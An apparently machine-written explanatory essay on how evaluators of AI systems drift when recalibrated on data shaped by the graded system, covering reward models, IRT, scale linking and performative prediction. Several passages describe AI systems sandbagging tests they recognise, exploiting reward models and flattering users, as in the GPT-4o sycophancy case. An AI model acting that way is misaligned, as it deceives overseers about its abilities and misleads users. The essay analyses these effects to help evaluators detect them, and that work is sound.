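# Keeping an AI evaluator valid when the system it grades shapes its recalibration

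## Evaluators, calibration and the way a graded system gets into the data

An AI evaluator is anything that turns an AI system's behaviour into a score, such as a set of test questions or an AI model that grades what another model writes. Both kinds need upkeep because test questions leak into training data or become too easy, and grading models have to score answers unlike any they were trained on. Developers therefore recalibrate an evaluator from time to time by re-estimating its parameters from newer data, which often come from the systems being evaluated. Researchers in educational testing have worked on a related problem for decades, because a school test has to stay comparable from year to year while teachers and pupils adapt to it.

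Suppose a company trains a chatbot, called the policy, using a reward model, which scores how good an answer to a prompt is. Training pushes the policy towards answers with high scores. Each month the company collects fresh answers from the policy, asks people which of two answers they prefer, and trains a new reward model on their choices. If the average answer scores 1.2 in January and 1.9 in June, what does the rise show?

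The chatbot may have improved. June's reward model may score the same answers higher than January's did. Or the chatbot may have learned habits that earn reward without helping anyone, such as writing longer answers. More than one of these can be true, and the average score looks the same in every case.

The numbers are invented, but the procedure is common and is called iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) describe the loop in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The latest policy writes two answers to each prompt, a labeller picks one, a new reward model learns from the picks, and the policy then trains against the new reward model. The loop is repeated because the policy drifts during training towards answers unlike those in the reward model's data, so the reward model ends up scoring text it wasn't trained to judge. In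 simulations where a much larger fixed model replaced the human labellers, Wolf and colleagues found that repeated retraining reduced the policy's exploitation of the reward model, though some remained after four rounds under every design they tried.

### Three kinds of evaluator

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking them. Calibrating a benchmark means using the results of many systems to estimate how hard each item is and how well it separates strong systems from weak ones. Many benchmarks are never calibrated, and developers just report the share of items a system got right.

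Calibrating a reward model means training it. The developer fits the model's weights to a set of preference labels, and recalibrates it by fitting the weights again to a newer set.

An AI judge is a language model that a developer prompts or trains to score an answer or to choose between two. A prompted judge often has no numerical parameter to estimate, so calibration is a looser business here: the developer rewrites the instructions, adds marked examples or moves a pass mark until the verdicts line up with reference labels, usually human ones. (Machine-learning papers also call a model calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often things happen. That is a separate meaning of the word.)

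### Learning a reward from comparisons

Preference data record only which of two answers somebody preferred. To get from there to a number for each answer, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for the prompt $x$. The reward $r$ is the number the reward model gives, and the function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two answers with equal rewards split the labellers evenly. A gap of 1 predicts that 73% prefer the higher answer, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising

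$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_k, y_k^{w}) - r(x_k, y_k^{l})\big)$$

over $N$ comparisons, where $y^{w}$ is the answer the labeller chose and $y^{l}$ the other one.

Both formulas use only differences between rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, accordingly describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw output as an absolute quantity. The January and June averages come from separate fits, and adding a constant to every reward leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so nothing in either set of comparisons ties June's zero to January's. A gap of 0.7 between the averages therefore doesn't show that people prefer a typical June answer to a typical January answer about 67% of the time, as it would if both were on one scale.

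The model also makes assumptions about the annotators. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference in that number matters, and comparisons are independent of one another, with no effects from particular annotators. It adds that real data often violate them. The assumption about annotators is a problem for recalibration. If the company hires a new team of labellers in April who prefer brisk answers, the formula has no term for the change in taste, so the new reward model will attribute it to the answers.

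### Item response theory

For benchmarks, the corresponding tool is item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational and psychological testing. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Item response theory*, describe these as latent factor models for people's answers to test items: behind the visible right and wrong answers the models posit an unseen quantity, ability, and estimate it. The simplest member is the Rasch model, in which the chance that system $i$ answers item $j$ correctly is

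$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_i - b_j)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the system's ability and $b_j$ the item's difficulty, both on one scale. A system whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination $a_j$ for each item, which sets how sharply the chance of success climbs as ability rises:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

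Take three systems with abilities 0, 1 and 2, and three items that all have difficulty 1 but differ in discrimination. The formula gives these chances of a correct answer:

| Ability of the system | Discrimination 0.5 | Discrimination 1 (Rasch) | Discrimination 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 62% | 73% | 88% |

An evaluator can infer a good deal about which system gave an answer to the item in the last column, but very little from the item in the first column, which all three systems have close to a 50% chance of answering correctly. A plain average gives both items the same weight. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) criticizes AI leaderboards mainly because averaging treats items as interchangeable when they almost never are.

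Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, calibrated six benchmarks using the published results of 102 language models. They fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark, which gave every item a difficulty and a discrimination. To evaluate a new language model, they held those values fixed and found the ability that best explained its right and wrong answers. They chose each next item to be as informative as possible at the current estimate of ability. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this method predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark better than random sampling did, with one fiftieth of the items. Many of the items with low discrimination had wrong answer keys.

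A fitted model can expose bad items in other ways too. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, says that reporting a total score as a full summary of ability assumes the Rasch model, the only model based on the difference between ability and difficulty in which the total loses no information about ability. Under that model, every item should correlate positively with the total score. The chapter reports a search of nine benchmarks for items that break such rules. Of the 50 most suspicious questions, human experts confirmed up to 42 as faulty, with ambiguous wording, incorrect keys or marking scripts that rejected "$7.00" where the key had "7".

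Some of this is easier with AI systems than with people. A pupil who is asked the same question twenty times will remember it, so nobody can directly observe a pupil's chance of success on one item. A language model that keeps no memory between queries can answer the same item hundreds of times independently. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that researchers can therefore test the formula for how ability and difficulty combine, whereas in human testing they have to assume it. AI is harder in another respect, because the method needs results from many test takers. As Federiakin observes, a developer who tracks one custom system on one custom benchmark has a sample of one.

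### Test takers and raters

Replacing the item's difficulty in the Rasch formula with a second competitor's strength gives the Bradley–Terry formula, as Stanford AIMS Lab explains. This similarity makes it easy to confuse two quite different arrangements.

On a benchmark, the AI system is the test taker, and calibration estimates the properties of the test items. A reward model or AI judge is like an examiner marking essays. It rates the graded system's outputs, and calibration adjusts the evaluator itself. If benchmark scores rise suspiciously, investigators should therefore look for items that have become easier, whereas if a judge's scores do, they need to check whether the judge has changed.

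A statistic from classical test theory can mean something different when it is applied to an LLM judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows this with the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently a test's yes-or-no items rank its takers. Zhu built 210 short science answers, each with a checklist of ten claims that it might or might not contain, and had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 mark each claim as present or absent. The correct marks were known because Zhu had built the answers. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's marks and 0.5231 for the correct marks.

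The coefficient of 0.52 therefore reflected a property of the answers rather than the reliability of the judge. In simulations, Zhu held the judge's error rate at its measured 4.72% and changed only how widely the answers varied in quality, and the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Comparison with the correct marks showed that the judge was lenient, accepting 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejecting only 0.1% of those that were present. A developer who tracked KR-20 from month to month could miss that leniency entirely, and could also be alarmed by a drop that occurred only because a batch of answers varied less in quality.

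### Validity, reliability and agreement with old labels

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a score, so the same score can be enough for a modest claim but not for a bold one. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) object to AI developers claiming general reasoning on the strength of results on graduate-level exam questions. In the chatbot case, the scores are enough to show that "June's answers score higher under June's reward model", but the claim that "Users now get better answers than they did in January" needs much more evidence. Federiakin describes test development as ruling out other explanations of a result. Here, the company would have to rule out that the reward model had become more lenient and that the chatbot had learned to score well without giving better answers.

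Reliability is distinct from validity. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define it as the consistency of scores over replications of a measurement procedure, such as another set of items or another rater. Systematic bias reduces validity but not reliability, because a bias that recurs every time is consistent. *Who judges the judges?* (2026), which concerns AI judges that check for legal compliance, gives the extreme example of a judge that passes every response and is therefore completely reliable but uninformative.

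Real judges show milder versions of the same fault. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) collected 541,000 judgements from 21 models and found that judges that consistently repeat their own verdicts often have a severe position bias, meaning that the order of two answers sways their choice. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven judges with small edits to texts. Some edits changed only the style and should not have affected the verdict, while others changed the substance in a direction that human annotators had agreed on. When set to be steady under changes of style, the judges scored 0.945 for steadiness and 0.319 for responding to changes of substance. They mostly failed to notice when a claim was made with stronger commitment. This matters for recalibration because steadiness is easy to check, and a team that selects judges for it may end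 up with one that also ignores changes of substance.

Agreement with human labels is usually a better test, but it still falls short of validity. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) includes a set of short essays that human markers barely agreed on how to rank. The average rank correlation between pairs of markers was 0.054, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is none. Giving the AI judges marked examples moved their scores closer to the human average but did not improve their ranking of the essays. The judges had learned roughly what mark people tend to give, which reduced their average error but didn't help them tell a good essay from a bad one.

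Old labels also become less useful as the graded system changes, because they describe old outputs. A judge that closely matched people's ratings of a chatbot's January answers can be trusted on similar answers, but by June the chatbot may write in ways that no January label covers.

### Four routes into the data

The graded system can shape its evaluator's recalibration in four ways, which often operate together but need different remedies.

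The *output route* is built into the monthly loop, because the graded system supplies the outputs that people label. A reward model can learn only the distinctions that its comparisons contain. If the June chatbot opens every answer by praising the question, both answers in every pair open with praise, and no labeller can record a preference against it. The route exists for benchmarks too, since item difficulties depend on which systems supplied the results. Hofmann and colleagues deliberately closed it by leaving the six models they meant to test, and close relatives of those models, out of the calibration sample. A company retraining a reward model can't easily do the same, because the current policy's outputs are the ones it most needs to score.

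On the *label route*, the graded system supplies the labels or influences the people who give them. It supplies them when a developer uses one language model to label data for another from the same family. Zhu lists a judge's preference for its own model's writing among the known faults of AI judges. Influence over people is harder to see. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case. In April 2025 the company made several changes to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28, three days after completing the rollout.

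OpenAI said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes taken together had weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. It did not attribute the problem entirely to the ratings. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users, both of which generally looked good. Its user trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of evidence that had gone into the training signal, so a bias in users' ratings would have made the model worse while improving its trial results.

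The *exposure route* opens when the graded system has seen the items or learned the scoring. For benchmarks, this mostly happens when test questions end up in training data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) compares the accuracy of 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU with that of 72 models from after June 2024 on MMLU-Pro, a successor designed to be harder. The newer models still scored markedly higher. The paper argues that total scores alone can't show how much of this reflects better models and how much reflects leaked or worn-out items. A good statistical fit doesn't rule out exposure either. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that answers to a coding benchmark copied from the web can fit the IRT formula perfectly and still measure memorisation. With reward models, exposure is normal, because a policy's whole training consists of learning what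 the reward model scores highly, which it can do without seeing the model's weights.

In the *behaviour route*, a system that can tell a test from ordinary use may act differently in the test, and recalibration then records the test behaviour as typical. This requires no leak and no influence over labellers. The Rasch formula shows roughly how large the effect can be. Suppose an item has difficulty 1, and earlier results on other items have established that the systems in the calibration sample have ability 1. They should answer the item correctly half the time. If they deliberately spoil half of their correct answers to it, the success rate falls to 25%, and recalibration raises the item's difficulty from 1 to about 2.1. On a test made up of such items, a later system of ability 1 that did its best would get half of them right and receive an ability estimate of about 2.1.

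## Why recalibration can confuse a better system with a more lenient scale

The calculation about deliberately spoiled answers treated the systems' abilities as known from other items. In an ordinary recalibration, the analyst doesn't know them and has to estimate abilities and item difficulties together from a table of right and wrong answers.

### One pass rate, two explanations

Suppose a chatbot takes a test in January whose items are all equally hard, and gets half of them right. In June its successor takes the same test and gets 73% right. On the Rasch scale, whose unit is the logit, the gap between ability and difficulty has grown from 0 to 1. Ability may have risen by 1 logit. Or difficulty may have fallen by 1, perhaps because the questions leaked or somebody loosened the marking script. The two accounts fit equally well, because the formula contains only the gap:

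$$\sigma\big((\theta_i + c) - (b_j + c)\big) = \sigma(\theta_i - b_j)$$

An analyst can add any constant $c$ to every ability and every difficulty in June's calibration without changing a single probability. To get an estimate at all, the analyst has to fix the zero of the scale somehow. If January's ability and difficulty were both 0, June's results look like this:

| What the analyst fixes | Ability in June | Difficulty in June | Conclusion |
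|---|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty is 0 in each calibration | 1 | 0 | The chatbot improved by 1 logit |
| Average ability is 0 in each calibration | 0 | −1 | The test became 1 logit easier |
| One trusted item keeps its difficulty of 0, and the June chatbot gets it right 62% of the time | 0.5 | −0.5 on the other items | Half of each |

The top two rows are conventions, and each determines the conclusion before anyone looks at the data. The bottom row depends on the empirical claim that one item hasn't changed, which could be false.

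The two-parameter model fixes neither the zero nor the unit of the ability scale. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so even the size of a gain depends on the choice of unit.

More answers from the same chatbot only make the 73% more precise. Psychometricians know this problem from differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when an item is easier for one group than for another at the same ability. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) notes that, in a standard model with at least three items, only a shift between the groups stays ambiguous as both groups grow without limit. That shift is the quantity the company wants to know. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025), which concerns country rankings in school assessments, shows that the usual rules for fixing the scale still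 leave each group with a free shift of its own.

Response data can show how much the difficulty of two items changed relative to each other, but not which item changed. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) gives an example with five Rasch items. The first three work identically for two groups, while the fourth is 0.6 logits easier for one group and the fifth is 0.8 easier. If the analyst wrongly assumes that the fifth item is the unchanged one, that group's average ability appears 0.8 logits higher and the first three items appear 0.8 harder. Both readings predict exactly the same answers, and in both the fifth item became 0.8 logits easier relative to the first. If the groups are January's and June's systems, and the last two items leaked in between, the analyst would mistake the leak for an improvement.

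The analyst could instead choose the shift that minimizes the total change across items. Wallin and Huang show that this recovers the correct shift here, because the median item hasn't changed. It would fail if three of the five items had leaked.

### What has to come from outside

An assumption from outside the calibration data can distinguish a better system from a more lenient scale. The analyst can assume that certain items have stayed the same, which is the basis of linking, or use an unchanged comparison group. Such a group is unusually easy to get with AI, because a company can store January's chatbot and run it again in June. If the old chatbot now gets 73% right too, the items have become easier or the marking more lenient.

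If the old chatbot still gets 50%, however, the company can't yet conclude that the new one is better. Questions that leaked into the new chatbot's training data are easier for that chatbot alone, and the old chatbot's score wouldn't show this. A comparison group catches changes that affect every system but misses changes in how one system relates to the test, which are more worrying when the graded system has trained on the evaluator's material.

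When the evaluator scores outputs rather than marking answers against a key, the analyst can use trusted labels for the same purpose. People whose standards haven't changed judge January's and June's outputs side by side, and the analyst fits the scale to their judgments.

Claims about AI agents have a related problem, because developers usually run newer models inside newer harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing agent benchmarks therefore can't show whether a gain on hard tasks came from the model or the harness. The paper instead uses LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems that models solve without a harness. People had labelled the problems easy, medium or hard before any model tried them.

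In a study of 66 models and 1,055 problems, Meng and colleagues estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone. Models released after September 2024 did better on the hard problems than these estimates predicted, by about 0.40 logits, enough to raise the solve rate from roughly 18% to 25%. The same answers would also fit if the hard problems had stayed as they were and the easy and medium ones had become 0.40 logits harder for newer models. That explanation is implausible because the text of the problems hasn't changed, but the results alone can't rule it out.

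### Reward models have a free constant for every prompt

Reward models leave even more open. A labeller compares two answers to the same prompt, so one can add any function $g(x)$ of the prompt to the reward and it cancels:

$$\big(r(x,y_1) + g(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_2) + g(x)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Each prompt now has its own free constant, instead of one for the whole scale. Suppose a reward model gives typical answers about recipes a score of 2 and typical answers about tax a score of 0. No labeller compared a recipe with tax advice, so the preferences don't support that gap. If recipes go from 50% to 80% of prompts, the average reward rises from 1.0 to 1.6, even though the reward model is the same and the answers are no better.

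Rescaling helps only partly. Before comparing two reward models, Wolf and colleagues rescale each model's rewards to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that models differing only by a constant and a multiplier count as equal. This can't remove a shift that varies from prompt to prompt. It also wouldn't work for tracking progress, because a company that rescaled rewards afresh on each month's answers would report an average of zero every month, however much its chatbot had improved.

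A better comparison is to score stored January answers and new June answers to the same prompts with June's reward model, then average the differences. This cancels $g(x)$ and any general leniency. The remaining difference could still reflect skill at getting high scores from June's reward model rather than better answers, and only labels from outside the loop can rule that out.

### Repeated retraining as performative prediction

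The company recalibrates every month, and each reward model influences the data for the next. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a theory of such loops. Their examples include a bank whose forecast of default leads it to charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Write $\phi$ for a model's parameters, $D(\phi)$ for the distribution of data that arises once the model is in use, and $\ell(z;\phi)$ for its loss on a data point $z$. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of solution:

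$$\phi_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\phi_{\text{stable}})}\, \ell(z;\phi)$$

$$\phi_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\phi)}\, \ell(z;\phi)$$

A *performatively stable* model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest *performative risk*, which is a model's loss on the data that its own use produces. In the formula for the optimum, $\phi$ therefore appears in the distribution as well as in the loss.

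One of their examples is a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is $0.7 + 0.2\phi$ and the forecast is $0.5 + \phi$, where $\phi$ is the parameter that retraining adjusts. If the forecast had no effect on the coin, 70% would be right. But forecasting 70% ($\phi = 0.2$) raises the chance to 74%. Retraining then produces a forecast of 74%, which raises the chance to 74.8%, and the process continues until both settle at 75%. That forecast is stable and accurate, but anyone who took it for the chance of heads without the forecast's influence would be 5 percentage points too high.

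The optimal forecast is about 83%, after which the coin lands heads about 77% of the time. This forecast states the odds less accurately, but its average squared error is lower because it makes the coin more predictable.

Wolf and colleagues point out that iterated RLHF fits this framework. The reward model plays the role of the model, and deploying it means training a policy against it. A reward model is stable if a full round of the loop leaves it unchanged. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) treats self-evolving language models as the same kind of loop and stresses that uncertainty propagates from round to round.

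Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions:

- The data respond smoothly. When the parameters change by some distance, the distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon$ times that distance. (They measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.)
- The loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times any change in the parameters or the data.
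- The loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least $\gamma$.

Convergence then requires $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so if this ratio were one half, the distance would shrink about a thousandfold in ten rounds.

Without these conditions, retraining can go on for ever. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so the retrained forecast alternates between 1 and 0. Something similar could happen with a reward model that favours long answers. The policy starts producing rambling answers, so labellers penalise length. The next reward model then favours curt answers, and labellers ask for more detail.

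### A stable evaluator can be wrong

Convergence isn't evidence of quality, even by the theory's own measure, performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal points lie close together when the loss isn't too sensitive to the data. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed problems in which the only stable point has the highest performative risk. This can happen when $\varepsilon$ lies between $\gamma/2\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$, where retraining is still certain to converge. Their title compares a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, whose listeners agree only because of where the person is speaking.

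Even a model with low performative risk may still not be valid, because performative risk measures only how well a model fits the labels its own use produced. Suppose a reward model favours flattery, the chatbot learns to flatter, and the raters enjoy it. Their labels then agree with the reward model, so retraining produces the same model. That model is stable and its loss may be low, and a team watching for drift between recalibrations would see none.

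Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a more hopeful result. Hardt assumes that the average outcome is $\alpha f^* + \beta h$, where $f^*$ is a signal that doesn't depend on the model, such as an answer's real quality, and $h$ is the current model's score. (This $\beta$ measures feedback, not smoothness.) With suitable regularisation, a penalty on large scores, retraining converges to a multiple of $f^*$ however strong the feedback is, so it recovers the ranking of the answers but not their absolute level. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for instance, unregularised retraining settles on scores that are twice the true signal.

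Even the ranking depends on the feedback being equally strong for every kind of answer. Suppose accurate answers have a signal of 1.0 and a feedback of 0.2, while flattering answers have a signal of 0.8 and a feedback of 0.5, meaning that a high score influences their labels more. Hardt's formula for the stable score, the signal divided by one minus the feedback, gives 1.25 for the accurate answers and 1.6 for the flattering ones, so the flattering answers rank higher despite their weaker signal.

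Two successive retrainings are enough to estimate the strength of the feedback if the signal and the feedback stay constant over time. Hardt shows that when both can change, the history of one retraining loop isn't enough to tell them apart without further assumptions. A company has this problem if its chatbot and labellers both change from month to month.

In the extreme case, a model trains only on its own output. Hardt shows that, given unlimited data, such a model doesn't change at all. By the same reasoning, an AI judge trained only on its own verdicts would be perfectly stable and learn nothing. Mixing in a fixed share of real data each round, however small, pulls the model towards the real distribution.

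### Later results on convergence

Other researchers have relaxed the conditions for stability. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest converges for a broader class of problems. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) drops every assumption about how the data respond to the model. It proves that picking at random among all the models produced so far is stable on average if the training method is *no-regret*, meaning that over time its average loss catches up with that of the best single model in hindsight.

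Performative reinforcement learning applies the same ideas to a policy whose environment changes in response to it. The monthly loop is an example, because the reward model is part of the policy's environment and changes with the policy's behaviour. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that existing retraining methods all aim for a stable policy, which can be worse than the optimal one, and proposes a method for reaching the optimum. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result on mixtures to this setting.

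Grading with a reward model drawn at random from a mixture could end the cycle of recalibrating the evaluator to each new policy. It is less useful for comparing January's scores with June's, because the reward models have no common zero point unless someone has linked their scales.

### Where the theory fails for a system trained on its score

The smooth response is the first condition to fail. As Wolf and colleagues note, a small change in the reward model can lead to a large change in the best policy, so the loop generally breaks the condition on $\varepsilon$ and the convergence theorem no longer applies. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) proves that the best policy can jump when two actions tie. If two answers both earn a reward of 2.00 and a recalibration adds 0.01 to one of them, a policy that always picks the best answer switches entirely to that one. Xu also proves that entropy regularisation,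 a bonus for keeping choices random, makes the response smooth again.

A larger bonus makes the change smoother. With a weight of 0.1, that extra 0.01 moves the split between the two answers only from 50–50 to about 52–48. Wolf and colleagues used a related penalty, on departures from the starting policy, with a weight of 0.0001. At that weight, the ideal policy would favour the better answer by a factor of $e^{100}$, which is effectively a jump. Real training stops short of the ideal policy, but in that case the theorem doesn't limit how far the answers will move.

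*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) points out that performative prediction assumes a smooth response instead of modelling what the people affected want. That is reasonable for thousands of loan applicants who each adjust a little. But a policy in training has one objective, the evaluator's score, and training searches for whatever raises it.

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that using the same model always produces the same data. In iterated RLHF, each round often starts from the previous round's policy, so the same reward model could produce different chatbots in different rounds. Restarting from a fixed checkpoint removes that dependence, though new labellers or users would still change the data. Farina and Perdomo extend the result to data that depend on the whole history of past models, which partly addresses this problem.

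The strong convexity condition also fails. Farina and Perdomo note that log loss, which is used to train reward models, isn't strongly convex without an added penalty, and for a large neural network the loss isn't even convex in the weights. This lack of convexity also limits their own result, since the no-regret guarantees they rely on are for convex losses.

The hardest problem to repair is that a chatbot's answers can influence the person who labels them. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on simulated loan applicants who could change features such as their number of credit lines to get a better score. These changes did not affect whether an applicant defaulted, so the bank always had a true outcome to learn from. If a chatbot's wrong answer persuades the labeller that it is right, the next calibration treats the wrong label as the true outcome, and there is no later event, such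 as a default, to expose the mistake.

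## Linking scales with anchor items

Testing agencies can't give this year's test to last year's pupils at the ability they had then, so they link the two years through shared questions. In the usual design, called *non-equivalent groups with anchor test* (NEAT), two groups that may differ in ability take different forms of a test, and some items, the anchors, appear on both. If the anchors are exactly as hard as they were, any change in how often people get them right comes from a difference between the groups.

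The analyst first calibrates each form separately, which leaves each with its own zero and unit. Stocking and Lord (1982), in *Developing a Common Metric in Item Response Theory*, took up the problem of putting two such calibrations on one scale. Two constants convert everything on June's scale to January's:

$$\theta^* = A\theta + B, \qquad b^* = Ab + B, \qquad a^* = \frac{a}{A}$$

$A$ stretches the scale and $B$ shifts it. Linking methods are ways of finding $A$ and $B$, or of making them unnecessary.

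### Linking by averages

Weeks (2010), in *plink*, a guide to linking software, sets out the two simplest methods. Both choose $B$ so that the anchors have the same average difficulty in June, after conversion, as they had in January:

$$B = \text{mean}(b^{\text{Jan}}) - A \cdot \text{mean}(b^{\text{Jun}})$$

They find the unit differently. *Mean-sigma* linking compares the spread of the anchors' difficulties, and *mean-mean* linking compares their average discriminations:

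$$A_{\text{mean-sigma}} = \frac{\text{SD}(b^{\text{Jan}})}{\text{SD}(b^{\text{Jun}})}, \qquad A_{\text{mean-mean}} = \frac{\text{mean}(a^{\text{Jun}})}{\text{mean}(a^{\text{Jan}})}$$

In the Rasch model every discrimination is 1, so $A$ is 1 and the link is a single subtraction. Suppose the chatbot company calibrates one form on a group of systems in January and another on newer systems in June, setting the average ability to 0 each time. Five sound anchors appear on both forms:

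| Anchor | Difficulty in January | Difficulty in June | January minus June | June, after linking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | −2.0 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.2 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Mean | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The analyst adds 0.8 to every number on June's scale. The average ability of June's systems moves from 0, its value by convention, to 0.8, so they are on average 0.8 logits better than January's. On an item of difficulty 0, that raises the chance of success from 50% to 69%. An item that appeared only in June moves from a difficulty of 0.9 to 1.7, and the company can now compare it with any January item.

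The five differences have a standard deviation of 0.1. Dividing by the square root of five gives a standard error of about 0.045 for the link. The standard error only measures how well the anchors agree with each other, so it wouldn't reveal a leak that had made all five about 0.8 logits easier.

Mean-sigma linking would give slightly different constants, $A = 1.03$ and $B = 0.82$, because the difficulties are a bit more spread out in January. A June item of difficulty 2 would then convert to 2.89 instead of 2.80. The stretch is noise, and it most affects items far from the middle of the scale.

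### Matching curves, fitting everything together, or fixing the anchors

Quite different parameters can predict nearly the same answers, so it can be misleading to average them. Two *characteristic-curve* methods compare the predicted probabilities instead. Let $P_j(\theta)$ be the chance that a system of ability $\theta$ gets anchor $j$ right according to January's parameters, and $P_j^*(\theta)$ the chance according to June's parameters after conversion. The analyst picks a grid of abilities $\theta_m$ with weights $w_m$ and searches for the $A$ and $B$ that minimise one of these sums:

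$$\text{Haebara:} \quad \sum_m w_m \sum_j \big[P_j(\theta_m) - P_j^*(\theta_m)\big]^2$$

$$\text{Stocking–Lord:} \quad \sum_m w_m \Big[\sum_j P_j(\theta_m) - \sum_j P_j^*(\theta_m)\Big]^2$$

Haebara's method compares the curves item by item. The Stocking–Lord method adds up the curves and compares the expected total scores on the anchors. Suppose that, at some ability level, one anchor looks 10 percentage points easier in June and another looks 10 points harder. Haebara's method counts both differences, but they cancel in the Stocking–Lord totals.

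That cancellation makes the link less sensitive to a single odd item, which is one reason Bilicioglu Gunes and Zeybekoglu Yesil (2026) chose Stocking–Lord for their simulations in *Examining the joint impact of missing data mechanisms and item parameter drift*. The cancellation can also hide changes in two anchors. Weeks adds that the one-way versions above treat January's parameters as free of error. Haebara's original proposal also converts January's parameters to June's scale and minimises both discrepancies together.

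*Concurrent calibration* fits all the answers at once, with a single set of parameters for each anchor, so it needs no linking constants. The analyst puts the answers in one table and leaves a blank wherever a system never saw an item. *Towards standardized patient reported physical function outcome reporting* uses this method to put health questionnaires on one scale, and lets each group of patients have its own average and spread. The drawback for a monthly evaluator is that June's answers also alter the estimates for January's items, so scores the company has already published can change.

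*Fixed parameter calibration* avoids this by holding each anchor's parameters at their January values and estimating only the new items' parameters and the new group's abilities. The analyst also needs to let the ability distribution move, as *Can a linking crosswalk table be applied to a different population?* does in linking two depression questionnaires. An analyst who assumed that June's systems had the same average ability as January's would underestimate a stronger group, and the new items would look too easy.

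### Which method, and how many anchors

The choice of method has mattered less than one might expect, as long as the anchors are sound. *Separate Versus Concurrent Estimation of IRT Item Parameters* compared the approaches with 10 and 20 common items. Concurrent calibration had less error in most cases, but not consistently enough to justify abandoning separate calibration.

Fischer, Rohm and colleagues (2021), in *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests*, simulated pupils taking four 25-item reading tests between grades 5 and 12, with 3, 5, 7 or 9 anchors between neighbouring tests. Three methods performed about equally well: mean-mean linking, a version of it that gives more weight to precisely estimated anchors, and fixed parameter calibration. Concurrent calibration produced a solution in only 813 of 1,600 samples. The software settings may explain some of these failures, because Fischer and colleagues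 had to use a different estimation algorithm for concurrent calibration to save computing time.

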